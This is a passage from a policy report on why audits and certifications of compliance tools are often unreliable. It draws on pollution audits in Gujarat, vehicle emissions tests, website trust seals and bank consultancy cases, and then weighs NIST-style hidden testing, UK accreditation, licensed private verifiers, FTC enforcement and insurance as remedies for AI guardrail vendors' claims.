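An independent auditor with good test messages and no stake in the result could tell deployers and regulators how much harm a filter misses. In principle, this could fix much of what is wrong with a market for compliance tools. But the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. In a two-year experiment in India, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and re-checked their work, false reports fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

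### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

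The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. If a plant submitted no audit, the regulator could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

A plant therefore needed a report, accurate or not, much as a deployer under a process rule needs a filter. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for a report. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Competition had pushed the price below the cost of a proper audit, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

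The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
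4. From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked some of those plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

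The clearest results are for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of the chimneys were within the limit, but the re-checks found only 41% within it. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
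| Dust readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within limits | 29% | About 5% |

The re-checks did not show the same cluster of readings just under the limit. They would have shown it if the cluster had an innocent explanation, such as plants cleaning up only as much as the law required or the regulator setting the limit at a level most plants could already meet.

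The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the new system did not work only by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one. The terms of the job seem to explain much of the false reporting, although the new terms did not end it.

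### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The limit is 30, and the average reading in the re-checks was 191. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change.

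The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Accurate reports probably gave only those plants much to fear, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half. By the same logic, honest tests of guardrails would change what deployers buy only if somebody acted on bad results.

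The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings are real, including the plants' records of earlier violations.

They also tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 and benefits of about $7,300 per plant. The estimate covers only two years, and they warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude.

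### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. A fixed fee from a central fund does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

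The higher fee almost certainly wasn't enough by itself to make auditors honest. Taking the measurements added an estimated 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing readings would have earned more than an honest one. Even in the second year, the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid auditors was 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the measurements cost. Auditors probably also feared losing future work if the re-checks exposed them.

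Weaker evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. The pollution levels that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also have mattered, since auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately if they had recently been re-checked.

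Re-checks would be harder to arrange for guardrails because testers can disagree about which messages are harmful. The experiment is still relevant to laws that call for independent audits of AI products, as an earlier version of California's companion-chatbot bill did before the requirement was dropped. If operators had been free to pick their own auditors, the audits might have produced much less information than the requirement's supporters expected.

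### Vehicle emissions tests in New York State

New York State fixes the fee for vehicle emissions tests but lets drivers choose the garage, which helps separate the effect of choosing the tester from the effect of the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 through 2010. A test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, whatever the result.

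Garages couldn't compete on price, but they could offer a better chance of passing. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the following year. Losing a customer is expensive for a garage that also does repairs. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, came to more than $2,200 a year.

For each garage, the researchers counted the others within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage as well as the area and year. Each additional rival added about 0.09 percentage points to an average pass rate of 93%. Since only 7% of cars failed, this equals passing one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. One more rival near every garage would have meant about 25,000 more passes over the four years.

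Bennett and colleagues did not observe mechanics cheating directly, and garages in busy areas might get better-maintained cars or be better at legitimate repairs. To test these explanations, the researchers looked at groups in which competition should matter more or less.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each additional rival |
|---|---|
| All garages | +0.09 points |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |
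| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Garages open for more than a year | +0.07 points |
| New garages | +0.29 points |
| Luxury cars | About zero |

The most telling result is that competition from other garages raised pass rates only for older cars, where cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but the car's computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes worked better on older cars. Competition also made no difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

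Some garages, such as those run by police departments and utilities, tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Where no other garage was nearby, their pass rate was about four percentage points lower than that of garages open to the public, though this may be because police cars and utility vans get harder use.

Nobody assigned garages to locations at random, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment in Gujarat. But honest differences between garages are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The pattern suggests that a fixed fee doesn't keep a tester strict if the customer can go elsewhere, at least when the tester also hopes to sell the customer other services. Audit firms that also do consulting are in much the same position.

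Stricter limits don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. They also found a sharp drop in the number of results at the threshold, similar to the cluster of readings just under the limit in Gujarat.

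### Seals of approval for websites

Lenient testing is one problem with certificates, and who applies for them is another. If a certificate is easy to get, the companies that most need to look trustworthy have the most reason to apply, a form of adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this in the privacy seals that websites paid to display.

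He studied about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked the test computers for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

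Sites with seals tend to be more complicated, so they have more ways to fail. When Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, those with seals still did worse, but by a smaller margin. The size of the gap also depends on which sites he counted. On TRUSTe's full membership list for January 2006, which included less popular sites, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

Edelman contrasts two organisations that certified websites. TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves, while BBBOnLine required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of the 287 sites BBBOnLine certified (1.0%) were untrustworthy. Both organisations charged the sites they certified, up to $7,000 or $8,000 a year, so a seal may still have value when the certified site pays for it.

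But the evidence for BBBOnLine's stricter seal is weak. With only three failures, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, which includes the rate for uncertified sites. Among sites with downloads or forms, those with the seal did somewhat worse than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and later stopped taking new applicants.

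TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusions of an earlier version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to get certified and every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It described SiteAdvisor as a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe also said that, of four certified sites Edelman had singled out, two had since left the program and a third had appeared on its list by mistake. Edelman (2006) accepted that the two had lost their certification, but his list showed which sites were certified in January 2006.

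Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's objection to the measure is partly fair, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's results therefore show that TRUSTe's seal was a poor guide to things users probably cared about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its rules. A certificate that a guardrail enforces its vendor's own policy could mislead buyers in the same way, even if the tester did everything correctly.

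TRUSTe's record on complaints is harder to defend. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints on TRUSTe's website since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including its public termination of the company Gratis Internet.

### Consultants who changed their reports on New York banks

Banks often hire consultants to review their controls after a regulator finds a problem, and the regulator relies on the consultant's report. Between 2013 and 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) took action against three consulting firms over such work.

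Deloitte's case began in 2004, when state and federal regulators found weaknesses in the anti-money-laundering controls of Standard Chartered, a British bank with a branch in New York. The bank hired Deloitte's financial advisory unit to review those controls. According to NYDFS, Deloitte deleted information from its final report at the bank's request and illegally gave the bank confidential information about other Deloitte clients (Financial Planning's *New York Temporarily Bans Deloitte from Financial Consulting*). In an email, a Deloitte partner referred to a "watered-down version" of the report (Comsure's *Deloitte to pay NY $10 million for misconduct over Standard Chartered*, 2013).

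Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to take no new consulting work at state-regulated banks for a year, according to Associated Press' *Regulators say Deloitte unit agrees to 1-year ban from new NY bank* (2013). Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year* reports that the state cited misconduct, violations of law and a lack of autonomy in its announcement. Deloitte said it was "pleased" that the investigation had found no evidence that it knew of, aided or concealed any violation by the bank.

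The case against PwC involved an attempt to get around sanctions filters. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi had told its staff to strip information about sanctioned countries from payment messages so that filters would find nothing to match. According to Posner (2014), the bank later selected and paid PwC to review its past payments, so that it could report them and help the authorities work out a fine.

PwC came across the stripping instructions during its review. Orrick (2014), a law firm, lists the changes that NYDFS said PwC made to its report at the bank's request:

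- It removed the English translation of the instructions.
- It removed a regulatory term for them, along with a discussion of the practice. WealthBriefing adds that PwC substituted a bland reference with no regulatory significance.
- It deleted several forensic questions that PwC itself had identified as necessary for the review.

NYDFS also criticised a PwC director who repeatedly put the client's satisfaction ahead of objective inquiry in emails, and said nobody at the firm had reprimanded the director. PwC withheld more than 20% of the director's pay after the investigation exposed the conduct, according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015).

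PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension from consulting for new bank clients. According to the settlement, PwC's work lacked the objectivity, integrity and autonomy that consultants need, though Posner notes that the firm was apparently not found to have broken the law. A PwC executive said the matter involved a single engagement (Associated Press (2014)).

The bank settled with New York for $250 million in 2013, before NYDFS learned what was missing from the report. In November 2014 it paid another $315 million for pressing PwC to weaken the report, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014). This second payment was larger than the one for the original violations and more than 12 times what PwC paid. NYDFS later told a court that the bank had instructed PwC to hide information to conceal the true scope of its misconduct (*Answer to Amended Complaint*, 2018).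 That is one side's account in a lawsuit, but it is consistent with the earlier settlements.

The third firm, Promontory, paid $15 million in 2015. Its case, like Deloitte's, concerned work for Standard Chartered.

All three cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the regulator's account of what the consultants did. Still, the published details suggest a subtler problem than invented readings. A consultant can do the work properly, find what is wrong, and then soften a paragraph because the client objects. Anyone who read only the final report would have had little chance of noticing the change.

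### The allegations against Delve

In 2026, the compliance start-up Delve was accused of supplying customers with near-identical security audit reports. Delve denied the accusation. Companies use such reports to reassure their own business customers that their data is safe, so a company buying a report may care more about having one than about its contents.

Near-identical reports could also come from real audits, because auditors work from templates and many small software companies rent the same cloud services and so have similar controls. The cluster of readings in Gujarat was similarly ambiguous until the engineering colleges went back and measured. To settle such a dispute, an investigator would have to examine the evidence behind individual reports and check whether the findings differ where the customers' systems differ.

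### Whether reputation and liability keep auditors honest

An auditor known for false reports should find it hard to sell them, because nobody will believe them. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where the general standard of auditing was low but some auditors performed well. The better auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties.

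A good reputation may therefore be worth paying for, but the researchers suggest that good auditors survive by using theirs to shield selected clients from the regulator's attention. Reputation did not stop the average auditor from misreporting. Nor did it stop Deloitte or PwC, which had far more reputation to lose than a small Indian audit firm. The two firms might have given in to clients more often without it.

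Reputation works best when the people who rely on a report also choose the auditor. In most of these cases, the company under audit chose the auditor, while a regulator or the public relied on the report. An auditor can then gain customers by being known among regulators as strict or among clients as accommodating, and being known as accommodating may bring in more work. Outside evaluators who depend on an AI laboratory for access to its models face a milder version of this pressure, even if the laboratory doesn't pay them.

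Liability can offset this if it is large enough and likely enough. The $25 million payment and two-year suspension presumably cost PwC much more than its fee for one review. But the changes to PwC's report were discovered only because NYDFS investigated a second time. Certifiers can also limit their liability by contract. In their terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings.

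The three New York consulting cases don't show how often consultants soften their reports. Three cases would be 10% of 30 reviews, but 0.3% of 1,000. The regulator also found these cases by looking at banks already in trouble, where consultants probably face the most pressure.

Official penalties can also make misconduct look rarer than it is. In 2010, New York State revoked the inspection licences of 66 garages and suspended those of another 109, together about 1.5% of the garages in Bennett and colleagues' data. Earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of garages and the second is a share of cars, but a regulator that looked only at its own penalties would have had little idea how common fraud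 was.

Duflo and colleagues could estimate a rate because they re-checked auditors whom nobody specifically suspected of wrongdoing. Even their 29% is approximate, because they chose some of the re-checked plants to cover auditors who worked under both systems. The figure comes from pollution audits in two Indian cities in 2010, and the rate for security audits or tests of AI filters could be much lower or higher.

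## Testing, accreditation and liability as ways to make vendor claims reliable

Public tests on hidden data have the best record of the arrangements that could make vendors' claims more reliable. When the US standards institute NIST tested face-recognition software this way, the share of failed searches fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, though vendors still differed widely. A UK accreditation scheme for tools that detect terrorist and child-abuse material grades developers' evidence, but its draft standards set no maximum error rate. US authorities have acted against vendors for false claims about compliance and accuracy, but the vendors paid little or nothing. Licensing private verifiers is still mostly a proposal.

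### How NIST tests face recognition

Developers give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) their software in compiled form, so NIST can run it without learning how it works. NIST runs it on photos that the developers never see and publishes the results with each developer named. In its test of age-estimation software, NIST charges nothing, accepts entries from any country, and lets each developer submit at most once every four months. The vendor doesn't choose the tester, pay it or write the report, so the tester avoids most of the pressures that the pollution auditors in Gujarat faced.

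In 2018, NIST tested 127 face-recognition algorithms from 39 developers, who made up most of the industry, on 26.6 million photos. Each algorithm had to match a photo of a person to a different photo of the same person in a large database. Searches failed 5% of the time in NIST's 2010 test, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

About 25 developers had overtaken the best face recognition algorithm of 2014, but NIST's Patrick Grother warned of "a very wide spread of capability across the industry". Competition and public rankings had not brought the weaker products up to the level of the best. A buyer who assumed all face recognition was now excellent could still have bought a poor product, although the rankings would have shown which ones to avoid.

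It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the tests. In a related report, NIST states that its free public evaluations "fostered improvements", which is plausible, but NIST is judging its own work. All the top performers in 2018 used convolutional neural networks, a machine-learning technique that the industry had adopted since the previous test and would probably have adopted without the tests. There was also no similar industry without a public test that could serve as a comparison.

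Vendors seem to care about their rank. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised that it ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest search test and that, in one scenario, its algorithm made more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. NIST has received more than 350 algorithms for a separate test of whether two photos show the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. If buyers ignored the results, few companies would enter or keep resubmitting.

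### Age estimation and selective advertising

Websites and shops use age-estimation software to keep minors away from adult content or alcohol, often because a law requires age checks, so this market is closer to the one for guardrails. In 2024, NIST tested six algorithms on about 11.5 million photos from US government sources. Five beat the best entry from NIST's only earlier age-estimation test, in 2014. On the visa photos used in both tests, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years. Face recognition improved much faster, and NIST did not test age estimation between 2014 and 2024.

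NIST has kept the test open since then. The table shows the average error in years for five entries on people aged 18 to 24. The figures come from the August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024). The entry names are NIST's labels.

| Entry | Mugshots | Border crossings | Immigration applications | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
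| innovatrics-001 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| roc-001 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| inbut-000 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| hzailu-001 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

The fourth entry did fairly well on mugshots but very badly on visa photos. Hanaoka and colleagues found that no algorithm was best in every case, and that rankings changed with sex, region of birth and image quality.

This gives vendors many first places to advertise. After submitting a new version in February 2026, ROC (2026) called itself the "#1 Global Provider for Age Estimation in Mugshot Dataset". Even if the claim is true, it gives a website little information about how the product handles selfies. ROC's earlier entry in the table was clearly better on mugshots than on the other photos. Buyers can look up the rest of the results, which most guardrail vendors don't let them do.

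Average error can also be the wrong measure. Suppose the legal limit is 18 and a website, to leave a margin, admits anyone whose estimated age is over 25. Software that is usually right but sometimes wrong by ten years will sometimes admit a 17-year-old, even if its average error is lower than that of software that is always wrong by three years and so never would. NIST therefore also reports how often software mistakes minors for people over 25. The lowest rate in its May 2026 report was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

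The remaining loopholes are fairly small. Entry is voluntary, so a weak vendor can stay out. Hanaoka and colleagues describe the entries as prototypes, which may differ from what a customer can buy. A developer can also use its past scores to adjust its software, but it learns slowly with three submissions a year.

### Planted launderers in invented bank data

Money laundering is harder to test because real bank records don't show who the undetected launderers are. The FCA has tried to get around this by inventing the records. Gosland, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report*, describe how the FCA and its partners built the dataset:

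1. They obtained real banking data that the source had already anonymised.
2. Specialists added known patterns of laundering, such as payments kept below reporting limits and money that returns to its starting point through intermediaries. They varied the patterns so that simple rules would not catch them all.
3. An algorithm generated new, artificial customers and transactions with similar statistics, adding randomness so that nobody could reconstruct a real person's records.

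The dataset's builders know where the laundering is, so they can count how many cases a tool misses. The project team tried standard detection methods on the dataset and found some patterns easy to detect and others hard, as it had hoped. In spring 2026 the FCA invited firms to apply for a "data sprint", an event where they would try out monitoring tools on the data.

Gosland and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their data. It contains only laundering methods that experts already recognise. The algorithm generates each transaction independently, so it struggles to reproduce behaviour that unfolds over time, which is a serious gap for a test of laundering detection. Some artificial customers have implausibly many accounts. In some cases the team couldn't tell whether a pattern came from the planted laundering or from the privacy method, so a vendor could train its tool to detect something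 that doesn't exist in real banks.

They also warn that firms might tune their tools to the planted patterns without getting better at anything else. NIST reduces this risk by keeping its photos private, whereas the FCA lets participants work with the data directly. Direct access is sensible for encouraging new ideas, but it makes the dataset a poor basis for ranking products. One of the partners, Napier AI, sells financial-crime software, so a future ranking would also have to account for a vendor having helped to build the test.

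### What a hidden test of guardrails would need

The largest practical difference from face recognition is that NIST runs that software on its own machines, while many commercial guardrails run only on the vendor's servers. A tester has to send each message to the vendor, which can store it and train on it. Vendors would therefore have to give the tester a copy of the filter to run in isolation, or the tester would have to use each message only once. Sending messages through ordinary customer accounts would also make it harder for a vendor to give the test special treatment.

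Retiring test messages makes it hard to compare results from one year to the next. A tester could deal with this by running old and new filters on the same fresh messages, if vendors keep the old versions available.

The test would also need far more harmless messages than BELLS-O, the comparison of 33 filters, used. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages with no false flags, or about 4,700 with one. The messages should include awkward cases, such as the nurse who asks about lethal doses. Several people should label each message, and the tester should report results separately for messages on which the labelers disagree.

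*Annexes 11-14*, which the UK communications regulator Ofcom wrote for its own scheme, list similar requirements. The tester has to obtain both illegal and harmless material, reduce the risk that developers have already used it, check its quality and update it.

A filter's detection rate depends heavily on the messages used to test it. In *CorrectGuard*, the Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three free filters on 13 public datasets, many of them made up of jailbreaks or prompt injections. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46% of the harmful items on average, although it had the highest detection rate for plainly harmful requests in BELLS-O, at 94.9%. IBM's Granite Guardian missed 59%, in an older and smaller version than the one in BELLS-O. A single overall score would hide these differences, so a public test should report each task separately.

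Even a good public test would not use a particular deployer's traffic, and Faulkner and colleagues note that privacy terms often forbid the deployer's staff from reading users' messages. They tried using a second AI model to judge whether the filter's decisions were right. A deployer that trusted every Granite Guardian decision would be right 58% of the time, while the best second model judged 84% of the decisions correctly. For Qwen3Guard the gain was smaller, from 68% to 79%, and that method helped on only six of the 13 datasets. A second model could be a useful warning system, but it can make the same mistakes as the filter, so it can't replace tests on messages with known answers.

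Product tests would still miss guardrails that a deployer has configured badly. A regulator could look for these by sending the same sort of hidden messages to the deployer's live chatbot, much as the FCA tests banks directly.

### Accreditation under the UK's Online Safety Act

Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice ordering a social media or search service to use "accredited technology" against terrorist content that users post publicly. For child sexual abuse material, including in private messages, a notice can order the service to use accredited technology or to make its best efforts to develop or find suitable technology. To be accredited, a product must meet minimum standards of accuracy that a government minister approves.

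Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), published in May, sets minimum scores for the evidence a developer provides about its product, but doesn't state how accurate the product must be. The developer answers questions and submits evidence, and an assessor gives each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or appears misleading. The questions fall under 16 objectives, grouped into technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. A product needs at least 80 out of 100 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, and 60 on each group and overall.

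Suppose each objective has five questions. Robust evidence on four and limited evidence on the fifth earns 21 of 25 points, or 84 out of 100, which is enough for performance metrics. On any other objective, robust evidence on two questions and nothing on the other three earns exactly 40, although the developer would have to do better elsewhere in the group. The developer must also show that its product "is able to detect" the material, but the draft doesn't define how much it must detect, so a thorough report on a mediocre detection rate might pass.

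Ofcom had considered an alternative closer to NIST's. Its consultation *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) included an option for independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or an outside assessor would run similar products on the same data. In May 2026 Ofcom chose the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

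Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to consultation* (2026) contains many of the objections. The National Crime Agency, which leads British work against serious crime, wanted test data with a stated mix of illegal and harmless material, and thought using the same data for every product could build trust. It also asked who could legally supply and store the illegal images, a problem that would not arise in most guardrail tests. Ofcom replied that even if it named a dataset, it could not easily know whether developers had run the tests honestly. That is a good argument against letting developers test their own products, but it applies at least as strongly to the tests they design for the audit.

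Other critics, including the Open Rights Group, were more worried about what accredited tools would do. They warned that scanning could undermine end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to everyone except sender and recipient. X wanted continuing evaluation on its own platform. Ofcom replied to both that it would consider the particular service when deciding whether to issue a notice. Cyacomb, which makes detection tools, asked how far a product could change before it lost its accreditation, and Ofcom postponed deciding how to treat updates. This question matters for guardrails because Lakera Guard's error rates changed noticeably within about six months.

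Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, had criticised related proposals on similar grounds. Under those proposals, large platforms would evaluate technology for detecting fraud and other illegal content, but Ofcom would not set concrete limits for the technology's performance.

By February 2026 Ofcom had issued no notices, and the power was still not in operation because the minister had not approved any standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. The government removed that obstacle on September 4 by publishing *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

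Ofcom stresses that accrediting a product does not mean approving it or endorsing its use. Vendors will probably advertise their accreditation anyway, and a buyer could easily read "meets minimum standards of accuracy" as a promise about error rates.

### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could also leave the checking to private companies and concentrate on supervising those companies. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would choose the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, carry out the checks, and compete on price and quality.

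One objection is that companies would pick the most lenient regulator, so regulators would compete by lowering their standards. Evidence from vehicle testing in New York State, where garages with more competitors nearby passed more old cars, suggests that this danger is real. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would audit the private regulators and withdraw the licences of those that missed their targets. Competition should then favour cheaper ways of reaching the target, since a regulator that missed it by lowering its standards would lose its licence.

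Whether that works depends largely on how likely a lenient verifier is to be caught. Suppose a verifier earns $50,000 a year from each of 40 clients and could attract ten more by being lenient, which would bring in an extra $500,000 a year. If losing its licence would cost it five years of current earnings, or $10 million, honesty is more profitable only if the government's annual chance of catching it is above 5%. A government could detect leniency about car accidents from crash records, but for guardrails it would need something like the hidden test described above.

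How the government pays verifiers may matter too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model such markets in *Both Eyes Open* and warn against rewarding private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, so the regulators would have little reason to improve their methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when the government finds something they should have caught. The random re-checks in Gujarat worked in a similar way.

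California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have put part of the idea into law. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Later bills in US states call such bodies independent verification organisations. Certification under SB 813 would have been voluntary, but developers who obtained it could have used it in their defence when sued over injury or property damage. California did not enact the bill in 2025.

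That reward could weaken a company's reason to buy a good filter. In the earlier example, the travel company had reason to buy the good filter only if it expected each miss to cost more than $36. If a certificate cut the expected cost per miss from $50 to $25, the company would go back to the cheap filter unless the verifier required the good one. Supporters can fairly reply that few victims sue today and that a strict verifier would reach many more companies than the courts do. But a bill that offers protection first and relies on verifiers to be strict takes a considerable risk.

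### Penalties for false claims

Vendors already face some liability for their advertising claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims, including those made to businesses.

The case most like check-box compliance concerns accessiBe, which sold a tool for making websites usable by people with disabilities. Owners of inaccessible websites can be sued, so many buyers presumably wanted legal protection as much as accessibility. The company advertised that its AI tool could make any website comply with international accessibility guidelines. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that this claim was false and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent. The company agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making such compliance claims without evidence.

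Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general text, little better than chance. The FTC said the model behind the tool had been trained to classify academic writing. Fomin found a similar but much smaller gap when he tested filters on data from a new source. The FTC ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims and to tell its customers about the order, but did not require it to pay anything.

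Both cases ended in settlements. They suggest that a vendor of guardrails that advertised a false detection rate could face similar action. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order, but a first offence costs little by comparison. If a vendor expected a false claim to bring in $5 million in sales, a $1 million payment would not deter it, even if the vendor were sure it would have to pay.

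Public tests make it easier to bring cases over misleading vendor claims. In a 2024 case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition as among the most accurate on the market, the FTC pointed out that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best in NIST's tests. No comparable ranking covers most commercial guardrails.

Vendors can respond to FTC cases by making vaguer claims. "Enterprise-grade protection" can't be proved false the way "detects 98% of attacks" can, and "up to 99%" is nearly as hard to disprove. The cases also protect only buyers who were deceived. A deployer that buys a filter so it has something to show an auditor gets what it paid for and has no reason to complain to the FTC.

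### Warranties and insurance

A buyer who does care about detection can ask the vendor to put its advertised figure in the contract. Suppose a vendor promises the travel company a miss rate of no more than 5% and agrees to pay $36 for each miss beyond that. If its filter performed like the cheap one in the earlier example, the vendor would owe $90,000 a year.

Two problems would probably defeat a simple version of this warranty. Software contracts often limit the seller's liability to roughly the fees paid, so a vendor charging $10,000 a year for the filter would lose at most about that much. The buyer also has to prove what the filter missed. Tying the warranty to a test would be more practical. Under the contract, a neutral tester could send the filter 1,000 new messages twice a year, and the vendor would refund half the fee if detection fell below 90%. Small deployers have little power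 to negotiate such terms, but an industry group or a large cloud company could do so.

Insurers could play a similar role, because they lose money when they misjudge a product. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI vendors' performance promises for some years. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer has to measure performance at the start to know later whether it has fallen, so this type of policy pays for a test that the buyer might have skipped.

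But insurers care about claims, and so about harm for which somebody is likely to sue or demand a refund. They have little reason to worry about hotel guests who never learn that a chatbot wrote the email that fooled them. Insurance can also weaken the customer's motive to prevent harm, which is why policies usually make the customer pay the first part of a loss. Insurers have little claims history for guardrails, so for now they may ask only which safeguards a company has, not how well those safeguards work.

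### Examiners inside AI companies

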